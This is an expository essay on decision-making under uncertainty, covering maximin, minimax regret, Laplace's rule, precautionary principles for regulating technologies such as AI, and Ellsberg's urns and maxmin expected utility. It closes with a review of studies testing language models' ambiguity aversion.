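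Wald's and Hurwicz's rules avoid the contradiction because they don't always rank C above A, the same weakness that made them rank a simple ban equal to a needlessly destructive one. Leximin ranks C above A but violates column duplication, since it ranks A and B equal when states 2 and 3 are merged and B higher when they are separate. Gustafsson concludes that dependence on how the states are divided is a problem for every plausible rule, so it can't be a decisive objection to Laplace's. This is a fair defence of Laplace's rule, but the regulator's decision may still depend on how the states are divided. Gustafsson considers a way of dividing them that separates two states only if some possible act would have different outcomes in them, but expects it to produce an enormous number of states.

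### What complete ignorance leaves out

Hurwicz then asked what follows from treating column duplication as a description of ignorance. He and Kenneth Arrow published a polished answer in 1972. If a rule ranks acts consistently, ignores labels, satisfies column duplication and never ranks an act below another that does no better in any state, then it can depend only on each act's best and worst outcomes.

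The simplified proof in *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* starts from the same comparison as Gustafsson's. An act with its best outcome in one of three states and its worst in the other two is as good as an act with the same best outcome in two states and the same worst outcome in one. An act that has the same best and worst outcomes and an intermediate outcome in the third state is no worse than the first act and no better than the second, so it must be equally good, whatever the intermediate outcome is.

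The disaster from abroad gave every act the same worst outcome, so any rule in the Arrow–Hurwicz family can separate the acts only by their best outcomes. Allowing the technology freely has the highest best outcome, so the most such a rule can offer a cautious regulator is a three-way tie, which is what Wald's rule gives her.

Maskin proposed the missing requirement, that adding a state in which all acts have the same outcome should not affect the choice. This leads to Laplace's rule when combined with consistent ranking, indifference to labels, a preference for acts that are better in some state and worse in none, continuity, and independence from the scale of utility. If we drop continuity and the chooser uses only the order of the outcomes, not how far apart they are, the result is instead either leximin or its optimistic counterpart. A very mild condition then selects leximin: at least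 once, the chooser must pick an act whose best outcome is lower than that of an act she rejects.

Maskin also derived Wald's rule from the order of outcomes alone, with continuity, column duplication and the same mild pessimism. Most of the rule's caution comes from ignoring how much outcomes differ. A regulator who follows Wald forbids the technology whether the worst outcome under limits is −10 or −999, because both are below 0. Maskin had a reasonable motive for ignoring size. Numerical utilities normally rest on preferences between lotteries with known odds, and he found it a little strange to rely on them in a theory meant to do without probabilities.

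Another way to deal with hopeless states comes from Puppe and Schlag (2006), who noticed in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* that Milnor had assumed the same outcomes are possible in every state. Suppose that the disaster from abroad would leave the public at around −2,000 whatever the regulator did, while every outcome in the original table was possible in both other states. Every outcome in the hopeless state would then be lower than any outcome in the other two. In such cases, ignoring the hopeless state and applying Wald's rule to the others satisfies all the axioms that were supposed to single out Wald's rule. The regulator would forbid the technology, as she did before the foreign disaster was considered. But if some possible act, such as a shelter programme, could bring the public back to 0 in the hopeless state, the outcomes would overlap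 and she could no longer ignore that state.

Mosquera, Borm and colleagues (2008), in *Characterizing cautious choice*, accept ties more readily. They distinguish searching for the best act from trying to avoid disastrous outcomes, and regard Wald's rule as a rule for the second task. They show that with infinitely many states, the rule can even permit an act that is worse than another in every state, because both acts can come arbitrarily close to the same worst outcome. They don't consider this a fault in a rule for avoiding disaster. Their position is consistent, but it doesn't help a regulator who can't rule out disaster and wants to avoid adding to it.

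### When planning for the worst makes sense

The philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known defence of Wald's maximin rule outside statistics. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he imagines people choosing the principles of their society without knowing their own position in it. He argues that they should judge each arrangement by how well the worst-off person would do. He thought maximin most suitable where three conditions hold together: the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares very little about gains above the minimum that the rule guarantees, and would find the worst outcomes of the other acts unacceptable. He did not recommend it for decisions in general.

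The regulator's case fully meets only the condition about probabilities, since she has no figure for the chance of harm. The public gains 60 or 100 from a benign technology, which is much more than the 10 it might lose under limits, and that loss is hardly unacceptable. Rawls's conditions therefore give her a reason not to allow the technology freely, but no good reason to forbid it.

Suppose instead that allowing the technology gives 2 if it is benign and −1,000 if it is harmful, limits give 1 and −500, and forbidding it gives 0 either way. These payoffs fit Rawls's conditions better. She should then forbid the technology under Wald's rule, minimax regret and Laplace's rule, and also under Hurwicz's rule unless α is above 0.998. If she maximised expected utility, she would forbid it unless the chance of harm was below about 1 in 500. Rawls's conditions make Wald's rule safe to use by restricting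 it to cases where she hardly needs it, because the other rules mostly recommend the same choice.

The economist John Harsanyi made much the same complaint in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975). He accepted that maximin sometimes leads to reasonable decisions, but argued that this happens only when it does about as well as maximising expected utility. In his example, a New Yorker can take a dull, badly paid job at home or an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight, and the plane might crash. Under maximin he has to stay in New York, however much he wants the other job and however unlikely a crash is. He could never cross a street or drive over a bridge either. Harsanyi thought it extremely irrational to make behaviour "wholly dependent on some highly unlikely unfavorable contingencies".

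This is a convincing objection to maximin under risk. But people have accident statistics for flights, and Rawls meant his rule for choices without reliable probabilities. The New Yorker also cares a lot about the better job, so his case doesn't meet Rawls's condition about gains. To extend the objection to the regulator, Harsanyi has to claim that she too has a probability, at least one implicit in the bets she would make. She can reject this claim and still agree with him about what to do. Limits are the best act for any chance of harm between 4 and 86 per cent, so she only has to believe that the chance is in that range.

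Economists also objected that maximin assumes infinite risk aversion. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who has recently discussed the rule as a guide for regulators, thinks this objection is mistaken when there are no probabilities, and so no risk to be averse to. He grants that it can succeed when the probability is known to lie within a range that is low throughout. If the regulator knew that the chance of harm was between 0.02 and 0.05 per cent, allowing the technology would have an expected utility of at least 99, but maximin would still lead her to forbid it.

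In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner used Rawls's three conditions to give the precautionary principle a narrower and more defensible form. On his version, a society should take precautions against the worst case when all three conditions hold and the threat is realistic. He asks the reader to choose between two options, one leading to either $100 or being shot and the other to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Risking being shot for an extra $50 seems foolhardy when the odds are unknown.

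This resembles the regulator's choice between free use of the technology and limits on it, where she gives up 40 to avoid a possible loss of 990, but not her choice between limits and a ban. Gardiner's treatment of climate change also suggests a looser reading of "cares little for gains". He counts the cost of cutting emissions as small because it is manageable and much lower than the possible damage, even though it is large in absolute terms. On that reading, his principle supports limits over free use but does not support a ban.

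The result depends on his requirement that threats be realistic. If the disaster from abroad counts as realistic, every act has an unacceptable worst case and the principle can't recommend any of them. If it doesn't count, the regulator can go back to the original table. But deciding which threats are realistic involves at least a rough judgement of probability, which she was supposed to lack.

Sunstein builds on Gardiner but doubts that Rawls's condition about gains often holds in practice. If a society can remove a possible catastrophe by giving up almost nothing, it should obviously do so, and it needs no special rule. Real precautions usually require giving up more, and a society that faced many possible catastrophes could impoverish itself by eliminating each of them. Suppose the regulator has twenty technologies like the one in the table and their utilities add up. Forbidding all of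 them instead of limiting them loses 1,200 if all are benign, which exceeds the loss from a single disaster, and gains only 200 if all are harmful.

He proposes asking how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much the chooser would lose by avoiding it. This requires a rough idea of the differences, but not of the probabilities. Moving from free use to limits is worth doing because it improves the worst case by 990 and lowers the best case by only 40. Moving from limits to a ban improves the worst case by 10 and lowers the best case by 60, so it is not worth doing. With two acts and two states, these are the same comparisons as in minimax regret.

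Sunstein suggests that when two options have similarly bad worst cases, the chooser should take the one with the much better best case. Applied literally to the larger table, which includes the disaster from abroad, this favours allowing the technology freely, as Hurwicz's rule does. The regulator can avoid that result by comparing the acts within each state, since the foreign disaster then makes no difference. But pairwise comparisons can produce cyclic preferences. For example, suppose that across three states act A has utilities of 0, 1 and 2, act B has 2, 0 and 1, and act C has 1, 2 and 0. If the chooser prefers whichever act in a pair has the smaller maximum loss relative to the other, B is preferred to A, C to B, and A to C.

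Sunstein, who uses AI as a main example, sees no good basis for saying that the chance of it causing horrific harm within fifty years is 10 per cent rather than 60. But he thinks eliminating its worst cases would sacrifice extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. He concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting for more information would be imprudent, and he applies this to AI, pandemics and climate change. He can accept people taking too many precautions as a result. His argument supports something like limits, but he rejects a ban in a hypothetical case where certain uses of AI cost $500 million and bring benefits of at least $600 million.

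Sunstein thinks complete ignorance of the probabilities is rare in regulation, and that officials can more often give a range. With the figures in the regulator's table, even a range as wide as 5 to 80 per cent is enough for her to choose limits, though a range of 1 to 10 per cent leaves her undecided between limits and free use.

### Outcomes nobody has listed

All of these rules need a complete table. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody can write one for frontier AI, because many of the possible harms have never happened and nobody has thought of them. They regard this as a deeper problem than Knight's, whose decision-makers could at least list the possible events. A new drug may damage the liver, but doctors know what liver damage looks like and where to look for it. It is much less clear what a biological weapon designed with AI would be like,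 or how anyone would use it.

Wald's rule is very vulnerable to this problem because a single new column can change which act ranks first. Suppose someone points out that the technology might be needed to stop a future epidemic. In that state, forbidding it gives −2,000 and the other two acts give 0. The worst outcomes become −1,000 for allowing, −10 for limits and −2,000 for forbidding, so the ban falls from first place to last. The regulator's decision then depends on which disasters her advisers happened to imagine, and an adviser with an interest in the outcome could propose a disaster that leads to the decision he wants.

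Carpenter and colleagues propose a more systematic way to fill in the table. One group would write detailed accounts of possible catastrophes, a separate group of insurance underwriters would estimate their probability and cost, and both would repeat the exercise regularly. They base this on a US programme in which insurers estimate their losses from hypothetical terrorist attacks, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta. They accept that some harms would remain unimagined, but expect the process to restrain excessive pessimism as well as complacency, because underwriters can give a low probability to a vivid but implausible story.

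Their method produces probabilities, so it helps people escape complete ignorance more than it defends any rule for acting in it. Rough estimates could still help a cautious regulator. Suppose the underwriters could tell her only that the disaster from abroad had at most a one in ten chance, and nothing was known about the probabilities of the other two states. The lowest expected utilities would then be −1,000 for allowing the technology freely, −109 for limits and −100 for a ban, instead of the three-way tie.

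## Ellsberg's urns and maxmin expected utility

Maxmin expected utility (MMEU) is a general rule for people who, like the regulator, can rule out some probabilities but can't settle on one. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) proposed it in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, partly to explain a pattern of choices that Ellsberg had described in 1961.

### The choices no probability fits

Ellsberg describes two urns, each holding 100 balls that are either red or black. The known urn has 50 of each colour, and the unknown urn could have any mix. A correct bet on the colour of a drawn ball pays $100, and a wrong bet pays nothing.

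Most people Ellsberg asked didn't care which colour they bet on in either urn. But most preferred to bet on red from the known urn rather than the unknown one, and the same was true for black. A small minority preferred the unknown urn for both colours.

Let p be the probability that such a person gives to red from the unknown urn. If he prefers the known urn when betting on red, then p must be below 0.5. If he also prefers it when betting on black, then 1 − p must be below 0.5, so p must be above 0.5. No value of p meets both conditions. The same argument, with the inequalities reversed, applies to the minority who prefer the unknown urn for both bets. These answers also contradict Knight's view of such bets, since anyone who treated the colours as equally likely would be indifferent between the two urns.

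Ellsberg's other example tests the sure-thing principle directly. A single urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow | Lowest possible chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 | $100 | 0 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | 0 | $100 | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | 0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

People very often prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but prefer a bet on black or yellow to a bet on red or yellow. This violates the sure-thing principle, because the second pair of bets differs from the first only by adding the same payment on yellow to both.

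Ellsberg collected these answers informally, but he cites a nearly identical experiment by John Chipman that supports them. He also told people about the conflict with Savage's postulates and asked them to reconsider. The economists Gérard Debreu and Paul Samuelson sided with the postulates. Others kept to their choices, including Savage himself when Ellsberg last tested him.

Wald's rule, Hurwicz's rule and the regret rule can't explain the pattern, because every bet has the same best and worst outcomes, and the regrets within each pair also match. Ellsberg proposed that people also respond to the quality of their information about the odds, which he called its ambiguity. Ambiguity depends on the amount, type, reliability and unanimity of the evidence, so a large body of evidence can still be ambiguous if the sources conflict. Showing people a small sample from the unknown urn, such as one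 red ball and one black, made them only a little less reluctant to bet on it.

### A set of priors and the value of a hedge

Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that a person with too little information to form a single prior uses several and applies MMEU to them. They credit the statistician Cedric Smith with an earlier version of the idea of using an interval of probabilities.

Suppose the person thinks the chance of black from the unknown urn is between 0.3 and 0.7. Let winning have a utility of 1 and losing a utility of 0. A bet on black is then worth 0.3, its lowest expected utility. A bet on red is also worth 0.3, because the chance of red is lowest when the chance of black is 0.7. Either bet on the known urn is worth 0.5, so he prefers the known urn for both colours, as most of Ellsberg's respondents did.

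A half-and-half mixture of the two bets on the unknown urn gives him a 50 per cent chance of the prize whether the ball is black or red. The mixture is therefore worth 0.5, although each bet alone is worth only 0.3. The mixture is a hedge, because the two bets do badly under different priors and combining them improves the worst case. Under expected utility with one prior, this kind of hedging has no value, because a mixture of two equally good acts is worth exactly as much as either act.

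One objection is that a person who may choose his own colour can hedge by tossing a fair coin and betting on black if it lands heads and red if it lands tails. This seems to give him the mixture, so the unknown urn should be as good as the known one. Ellsberg mentions in a footnote that Howard Raiffa's students could do this in some experiments, and he avoids the problem in his own questions by fixing the colour.

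The order of the draw and the coin toss matters. In Gilboa and Schmeidler's mixture, the ball is drawn first, which fixes the state, and the coin then decides the prize. Someone who tosses the coin first then holds an ordinary bet on one colour, which he values at 0.3. He can avoid valuing the plan at 0.3 only by judging it as a whole before the toss, and it is hard to see why someone who understood the plan should not do that.

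### The six axioms

Gilboa and Schmeidler use the framework that Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann introduced in 1963, in which an act gives a lottery with known odds in each state. A constant act gives the same lottery in every state. The mixture αf + (1 − α)g combines the lotteries of acts f and g state by state, with weight α on f and 1 − α on g.

In the table, f ≿ g means that the agent likes f at least as much as g, f ≻ g means that he strictly prefers f to g, and f ∼ g means that he is indifferent between them. The weights α and β are strictly between 0 and 1.

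| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Weak order | f ≿ g or g ≿ f; if f ≿ g and g ≿ h, then f ≿ h | The agent can rank all acts consistently |
| Certainty independence | For constant h: f ≻ g if and only if αf + (1 − α)h ≻ αg + (1 − α)h | Mixing both acts with the same constant act doesn't change their order |
| Continuity | If f ≻ g ≻ h, then αf + (1 − α)h ≻ g and g ≻ βf + (1 − β)h for some α and β | No act is infinitely better or worse than another |
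| Monotonicity | If f(s) ≿ g(s) in every state s, then f ≿ g | An act at least as good in every state is at least as good overall |
| Uncertainty aversion | If f ∼ g, then αf + (1 − α)g ≿ f | Mixing two equally good acts never makes things worse |
| Non-degeneracy | f ≻ g for some f and g | The agent is not indifferent to everything |

Most of these axioms are standard. The new one is certainty independence, which requires independence only for mixtures with constant acts. The usual independence axiom covers mixtures with any act h, and the urns show why an ambiguity-averse person would reject it.

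Suppose he can choose between a bet on black from the unknown urn, worth 0.3, and a ticket with a known 35 per cent chance of the same prize, worth 0.35. He prefers the ticket. Now suppose each option is mixed half and half with a bet on red from the unknown urn. The mixture with the bet on black is worth 0.5, because the two bets hedge each other perfectly. The mixture with the ticket is worth 0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.325, because the ticket does nothing to offset the bet on red. His preference has reversed, which violates full independence.

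Such a reversal can't happen if the added act is constant, because a constant act has the same expected utility under every prior and so can't hedge anything. For example, if the bet on black and the 35 per cent ticket are each mixed half and half with a ticket that has a known 60 per cent chance, the bet is worth 0.45 and the 35 per cent ticket is worth 0.475, so the 35 per cent ticket is still worth more. Gilboa and Schmeidler add that people can picture a mixture with a constant act more easily than one with an arbitrary act, and are therefore less likely to reverse their preferences.

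Certainty independence allows the agent to value hedging but doesn't require it to. Uncertainty aversion adds that an agent indifferent between two bets must like a mixture of them at least as much as either one. For the bets on black and red, the agent strictly prefers the mixture.

### The theorem and its proof

An agent's preferences satisfy the first five axioms if and only if there is a utility function u and a set of priors C such that, for all acts f and g:

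f ≿ g exactly when min over P in C of E_P[u(f)] ≥ min over P in C of E_P[u(g)]

E_P is the expectation under the prior P. The set C is non-empty, closed and convex, so it includes its boundary and every weighted average of its members. The utility function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit. C is unique if and only if the sixth axiom holds, because any set can represent the preferences of someone who is indifferent to everything.

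The set of priors must be convex to be unique. A person with only two priors, 0.3 and 0.7, makes the same choices as someone with the whole interval between them, because the lowest expected utility always occurs at one end. The theorem therefore represents both people by the interval.

It is easy to check that MMEU satisfies the axioms. To prove the converse, Gilboa and Schmeidler start with constant acts. For these acts, certainty independence is the ordinary independence axiom from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of lotteries, and the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem supplies the utility function.

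They then define each act's value as the utility of a lottery that is exactly as good as the act. Such a lottery exists because monotonicity places the act between its best and worst outcomes, and continuity guarantees that some lottery between those two outcomes is exactly as good. For the bet on black, the lottery is a known 30 per cent chance of the prize.

An act's value depends only on its utilities in each state, so we can write the bet on black as (1, 0) and the bet on red as (0, 1), with the utility if the ball is black first. Let I(a) be the value of a list of utilities a. The axioms give I these properties:

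- Raising any of the utilities never lowers I, by monotonicity.
- I(ka) = k·I(a) for any positive number k, and adding a constant c to every utility raises I by c. Both follow from certainty independence.
- I(a + b) ≥ I(a) + I(b), by uncertainty aversion.

To prove the inequality, suppose that a and b have equal values. An equal mixture of the two is then at least as good as either, and doubling gives the result. If one has a lower value, we add a constant to it until the values are equal, apply the same argument, and subtract the constant. A function that scales in this way and satisfies the inequality is called superlinear. In the example, I(1, 0) + I(0, 1) is 0.6, but I(1, 1) is 1. With a single prior, the two sides would always be equal.

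Each prior comes from a separating hyperplane, a flat boundary between two convex sets that don't overlap. For each list b with a positive value I(b), Gilboa and Schmeidler look for a prior under which b's expected utility equals I(b) and every other list's expected utility is at least its own value. The first set contains every list with a value above 1. The second contains every list that nowhere exceeds (1, 1), every list that nowhere exceeds b/I(b), and all mixtures of these.

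With the urn, we can draw this boundary. The bet on black has b/I(b) = (1/0.3, 0), or about (3.33, 0). The boundary is the line through that point and (1, 1), which is

0.3x + 0.7y = 1

where x is the utility if the ball is black and y the utility if it is red. The coefficients are the prior we want, with a 0.3 chance of black. The bet on red gives a line with the coefficients reversed, and so a 0.7 chance of black. Collecting the priors for all lists, and filling in their averages and limits, gives C, which here is the interval from 0.3 to 0.7. The value of each act is its minimum over C because its own prior attains that value and no other prior in C goes below it.

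The proof that C is unique also uses a hyperplane. If two different closed, convex sets represented the same preferences, one would contain a prior outside the other. A hyperplane separating that prior from the other set would correspond to an act whose minimum expected utility differs between the two sets.

### How cautious the rule is, and whether it prevents ruin

The size of C, the set of priors, determines how cautious the agent is. The agent maximizes expected utility if C contains one prior and follows Wald's rule if it contains all of them. Under Wald's rule, a bet on the unknown urn is worth 0 because the urn might hold no balls of the winning colour, so the agent would rather bet on a known urn with one winning ball in a hundred.

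With the interval from 0.3 to 0.7, he would choose a known urn with 31 winning balls over the unknown one. If the unknown urn contains 50 balls of each colour, this choice lowers his chance of winning by 19 percentage points. Ellsberg found that many people still preferred the known urn when it had 49 winning balls instead of 50, but switched to the unknown urn once the known urn's odds became poor enough.

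Ruin is an outcome like any other in this theory. By continuity, if an agent prefers a gain to his present position and his present position to ruin, he must accept some small chance of ruin in exchange for a large enough chance of the gain. An agent who refuses every gamble with any chance of ruin therefore violates the axioms.

MMEU can lead an agent to choose the option with the higher estimated chance of ruin. Suppose one course of action has a known 60 per cent chance of ruin, while the chance for another is between 20 and 70 per cent. If survival is worth 1 and ruin 0, the lowest expected utilities are 0.4 and 0.3, so the agent chooses the first course. Someone whose best guess for the second was 45 per cent would think this a bad choice. Ellsberg saw the same danger in his own version of the rule. It favours familiar courses, whose odds people think they know, over innovations, whose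 ambiguities are easier to notice. He warned that people could therefore keep to a risky tradition, and that their confidence in it might come from ignoring "treacherous possibilities".

The agent's choices also depend on how many decisions it evaluates together. Suppose each repetition of an activity carries an independent chance of ruin between 0 and 1 per cent. Gilboa and Schmeidler model independence by multiplying priors from the separate sets, so the lowest chance of surviving a hundred repetitions is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. An agent that judges each repetition separately sees only a 1 per cent chance of ruin in the worst case, and may accept a series that it would refuse as a whole.

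### Information or attitude

The theorem derives C from preferences, so C describes how the agent chooses rather than what the agent knows. Gilboa and Schmeidler encourage the second reading when they explain the urn choices by a lack of information. Two people could both learn that the unknown urn has between 30 and 70 black balls, and one might act on the interval from 0.3 to 0.7 while the other acted on 0.45 to 0.55. The theorem gives no way to tell whether the second person has better information or is just bolder.

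Ellsberg's own rule makes the ambiguity explicit. He thought that judging acts only by the worst reasonable prior wasted whatever evidence people had for a best estimate. He therefore proposed a weighted average:

value = ρ × expected utility under the best estimate + (1 − ρ) × lowest expected utility

The weight ρ is the person's confidence in the estimate. If the best estimate for black is 0.5, the range is 0.3 to 0.7, and ρ is 1/4, a bet on black is worth 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.35. An MMEU agent with priors from 0.35 to 0.65 gives it the same value. The two agree on every act, because averaging each prior in the original range with the best estimate, with weight ρ on the estimate, produces the MMEU agent's smaller range. So the set in MMEU can reflect a judgement about how much weight the worst case deserves.

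Ellsberg described this attitude as conservative rather than pessimistic. The person acts as if the worst were somewhat more likely than his best estimate implies, but doesn't expect it to happen. Ellsberg imagined a defender of Savage objecting that this counts the worst possibilities twice, because the best estimate already includes them. The cautious person replies that he would rely on his estimate if he were betting pennies, but that when the stakes are high he also wants to know how much he might reasonably lose. Ellsberg found neither side's argument conclusive.

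Gilboa and Schmeidler also read C as the set of possible distributions in a statistical problem. For Wald's inspector, C would contain the distribution of the observations for each possible share of defective items. The statement of the problem then fixes C, and its members describe ways the world might be, rather than opinions the agent might hold. They conclude that their axioms imply Wald's criterion, by which they mean minimax loss, not minimax regret. This gives Wald's rule a justification in terms of preferences, but the axioms guarantee only that some set represents the agent's choices, not that it is the set the statistician wrote down.

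### Rival theories

Schmeidler had earlier proposed Choquet expected utility, a theory with non-additive probabilities. A person might give black and red a weight of 0.3 each, even though "black or red" is certain and has a weight of 1. The theory differs from MMEU in general, but Gilboa and Schmeidler explain that the two agree when the weights satisfy a condition called convexity and MMEU uses the set of all priors that give each event at least its weight. In this example, those priors again give black a probability from 0.3 to 0.7.

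Other theories change how the agent uses the set. Alpha-maxmin applies Hurwicz's idea to expected utilities, giving a weight of α to the highest and 1 − α to the lowest. With α at 1/4, a bet on black whose expected utility ranges from 0.3 to 0.7 is worth 0.4. The bet is also worth 0.4 to an MMEU agent with a range of 0.4 to 0.6, and the two agents would agree about every bet on this urn. Alpha-maxmin was meant to separate attitude from information, but an observer can't separate them using choices of this kind.

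Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed smooth ambiguity preferences in 2005. Their agent attaches probabilities to the priors themselves, then averages a concave function φ of the expected utilities:

V(f) = Σ μ(P) · φ(E_P[u(f)])

Here μ(P) is the probability of the prior P. Suppose the probability of black is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7, and φ is the square root. The bet on black is then worth the same as a bet with a known chance of about 0.48. A more strongly curved φ lowers this towards 0.3. The theory separates the agent's attitude to ambiguity, represented by φ, from its information, represented by μ. But μ requires the agent to assign probabilities to priors, and an agent facing Knightian uncertainty is supposed to lack probabilities.

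Fabio Maccheroni, Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini introduced variational preferences in 2006. The agent considers every prior P, adds a penalty c(P) for implausible ones, and values an act f by the minimum of E_P[u(f)] + c(P) over all priors. MMEU is the special case in which the penalty is zero inside C and infinite outside it. A gradual penalty avoids this sharp cutoff, under which a prior that assigns a chance of 0.30 counts fully and one that assigns 0.29 is ignored.

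It also makes caution depend on the stakes. Let the penalty be 2(p − 0.5)², where p is the chance of winning. A bet on a prize with a utility of 1 is then worth 0.375, the same as a known 37.5 per cent chance of the prize. If the prize's utility is 0.1, the bet is worth the same as a known chance of nearly 49 per cent. This fits Ellsberg's cautious person, who trusts his best estimate when betting pennies. Under MMEU the equivalent known chance is 30 per cent for both prizes, because certainty independence requires the value of a bet to scale with its utilities.

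Truman Bewley's approach, which Gilboa and Schmeidler list among the alternatives in the published 1989 version of their paper, drops the assumption that the agent can rank all acts. The agent prefers one act to another only if it has a higher expected utility under every prior in the set. He can't rank a bet on the known urn, worth 0.5, against a bet on black from the unknown urn, worth between 0.3 and 0.7. Bewley adds that such an agent keeps what he has unless something else is clearly better. Dropping the assumption allows the agent to satisfy full independence, and the approach describes Keynes's undecided walker better than MMEU does. But an agent already on a path that may lead to ruin will stay on it unless an alternative is better under every prior.

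### What people choose

Ambiguity aversion is common but not universal. *Decision Theory with a Hilbert Space as Possibility Space* (2017) cites Jörg Oechssler and Alex Roomets's 2015 review of 39 experiments based on Ellsberg's. The median share of ambiguity-averse subjects was 59 per cent, so in a typical study about two people in five were neutral or preferred the unknown odds.

Attitudes also depend on how likely a win is. In a survey also from 2015, Stefan Trautmann and Gijs van de Kuilen report aversion to ambiguity when a gain is moderately or very likely, but often a preference for it when a gain is unlikely. For example, if one urn holds ten balls of each of ten colours and another holds the same colours in unknown proportions, many people would rather bet on a given colour from the second urn. An MMEU agent who treats the colours alike never would, because the ten chances add up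 to 100 per cent, so the lowest chance for any one colour can't be above 10 per cent.

Alpha-maxmin can fit this. If the chance of the colour is between 2 and 30 per cent and α is 0.35, the bet is worth the same as one with a known 11.8 per cent chance. With the same α, a range of 30 to 70 per cent is worth the same as a known 44 per cent chance, so the person still avoids the two-colour unknown urn. For losses, the survey describes roughly the opposite pattern, with aversion when the loss is unlikely. A rare disaster is an unlikely loss, so people's behaviour should come closest to MMEU when they face one.

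In a 2007 study, Yoram Halevy questioned whether the missing probabilities are what people dislike. He used four urns, each holding ten balls. The first had five red and five black balls, and the second had an unknown mixture of the two colours. The number of red balls in the third was drawn from 0 to 10, with each number equally likely. The fourth was either all red or all black, with equal chances. In the main round, 104 subjects chose a colour to bet on for each urn and then stated the lowest price at which they would sell the bet.

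The three urns other than the unknown one each give a known chance of one half, but two of them do so in two stages. Under MMEU, people should price bets on these three urns equally. Halevy found that people who did so were nearly always neutral about the unknown urn, while those who disliked the unknown urn usually priced the two-stage urns differently. Many people may therefore be reacting to odds in several stages rather than to unknown odds. A 2015 study by Mohammed Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Laetitia Placido found a much weaker link, so Halevy's result casts doubt on MMEU as an account of people's psychology but does not refute it.

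*An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion* (2022) uses a different design, which produces a direct conflict with MMEU. The known urn has 49 white and 51 red balls, and the unknown urn has 100 balls, each green or yellow. Subjects may bet $10 on white, green or yellow. They see two draws from the unknown urn, with replacement, and must decide in advance which color to bet on after each possible result.

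Suppose a subject plans to bet on whichever colour is drawn first. If the share of green is q, he wins with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is at least one half for every q. Betting on white wins with probability 0.49. The plan is therefore better under every possible prior, so always betting on white, as an ambiguity-averse person might at first want to, violates MMEU as well as expected utility.

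More general tests also suggest that Ellsberg's questions may exaggerate how badly expected utility fits. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) tested the full set of axioms behind expected utility in laboratory experiments with known and unknown odds. People's choices were as consistent with expected utility when the odds were unknown as when they were known, although unknown odds left more room for rival theories and people varied considerably. Ellsberg chose questions on which the theories disagree, so his results can be right even if expected utility describes most choices about as well under unknown odds as under known ones.

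Researchers who want to compare the theories need to know both which urn people pick and how strong their aversion is. *An Anonymized Urn-Based Experimental Dataset on Decision-Making under Risk and Ambiguity* (2026) provides raw data on people's choices and the stakes they offered.

### What language models choose

Several groups have recently put Ellsberg's questions to language models. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) included the two-urn questions for both colours in a set of sixteen tests of human biases. They collected 100 answers to each test from GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B. Every answer these four models gave to the urn questions either fitted expected utility or matched the usual human choice.

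Their main result is that larger and more advanced models answer questions about preferences more like people do. Most of Gemini's answers were human-like on five of the six preference questions, Claude's on four, and GPT-4's and Llama's on three each. But these totals combine the urns with questions about loss aversion, impatience and the like, so they are poor evidence about ambiguity in particular. Ellsberg's questions are also famous, so the models may have repeated an answer from their training text.

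Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested small open models, including versions of Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3. In a typical prompt, the known urn has 25 red and 25 black balls, the unknown urn has 50 in an unspecified ratio, and drawing red wins $30. Most of the models chose the known urn almost every time, much more often than people do. One version of Olmo 3 seemed neutral because its choices mostly depended on the order of the options.

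This looks like extreme ambiguity aversion, but the design doesn't rule out two other explanations. Red wins in both urns, so a model that maximises expected utility with a single prior would choose the known urn if it put the share of red in the unknown urn slightly below one half. If it put the share at exactly one half, it would be indifferent and might break every tie in favour of the known urn. The second explanation is plausible for the smallest Qwen3 model, which followed expected value closely when Tak and colleagues gave it known odds.

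In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet Ellsberg-style urn problems to measure how closely their choices followed expected utility. He rules out using the results as a test for ambiguity aversion, because his statistical model assumes that the chooser has a single prior. He regards MMEU as a plausible alternative standard, but notes that taking a minimum makes the value function kinked and harder to estimate with his methods.

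None of these studies soundly tests whether language models are ambiguity-averse, and the models they used are either old or small by the standards of late 2026. A better test would ask about both colours in unfamiliar wording, vary the order of the options, and lower the number of winning balls in the known urn until the model switched urns. It could also offer the half-and-half mixture. If a model consistently paid more for the mixture than for a bet on either colour, it would be choosing as if it had a set of priors. Neither a single prior nor a tie-breaking rule could explain that pattern.

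## An urn with news halfway: updating and changes of plan

Ellsberg's three-colour urn raises a further problem for MMEU if news arrives before the bet is settled. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion, and an MMEU agent prefers a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". Suppose someone draws a ball, keeps it hidden, and announces whether it is yellow. If the ball is yellow, both bets win. If it isn't, the agent now prefers "red or yellow". Whichever announcement it hears, the agent no longer strictly prefers the bet it chose at the start.

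Let winning have utility 1 and losing utility 0, and let n be the number of black balls, from 0 to 60. Each n gives a prior. A bet on "black or yellow" wins with probability 60/90, or 2/3, whatever n is. A bet on "red or yellow" loses only on black, so it wins with probability 1 − n/90, which has a minimum of 1/3 at n = 60.

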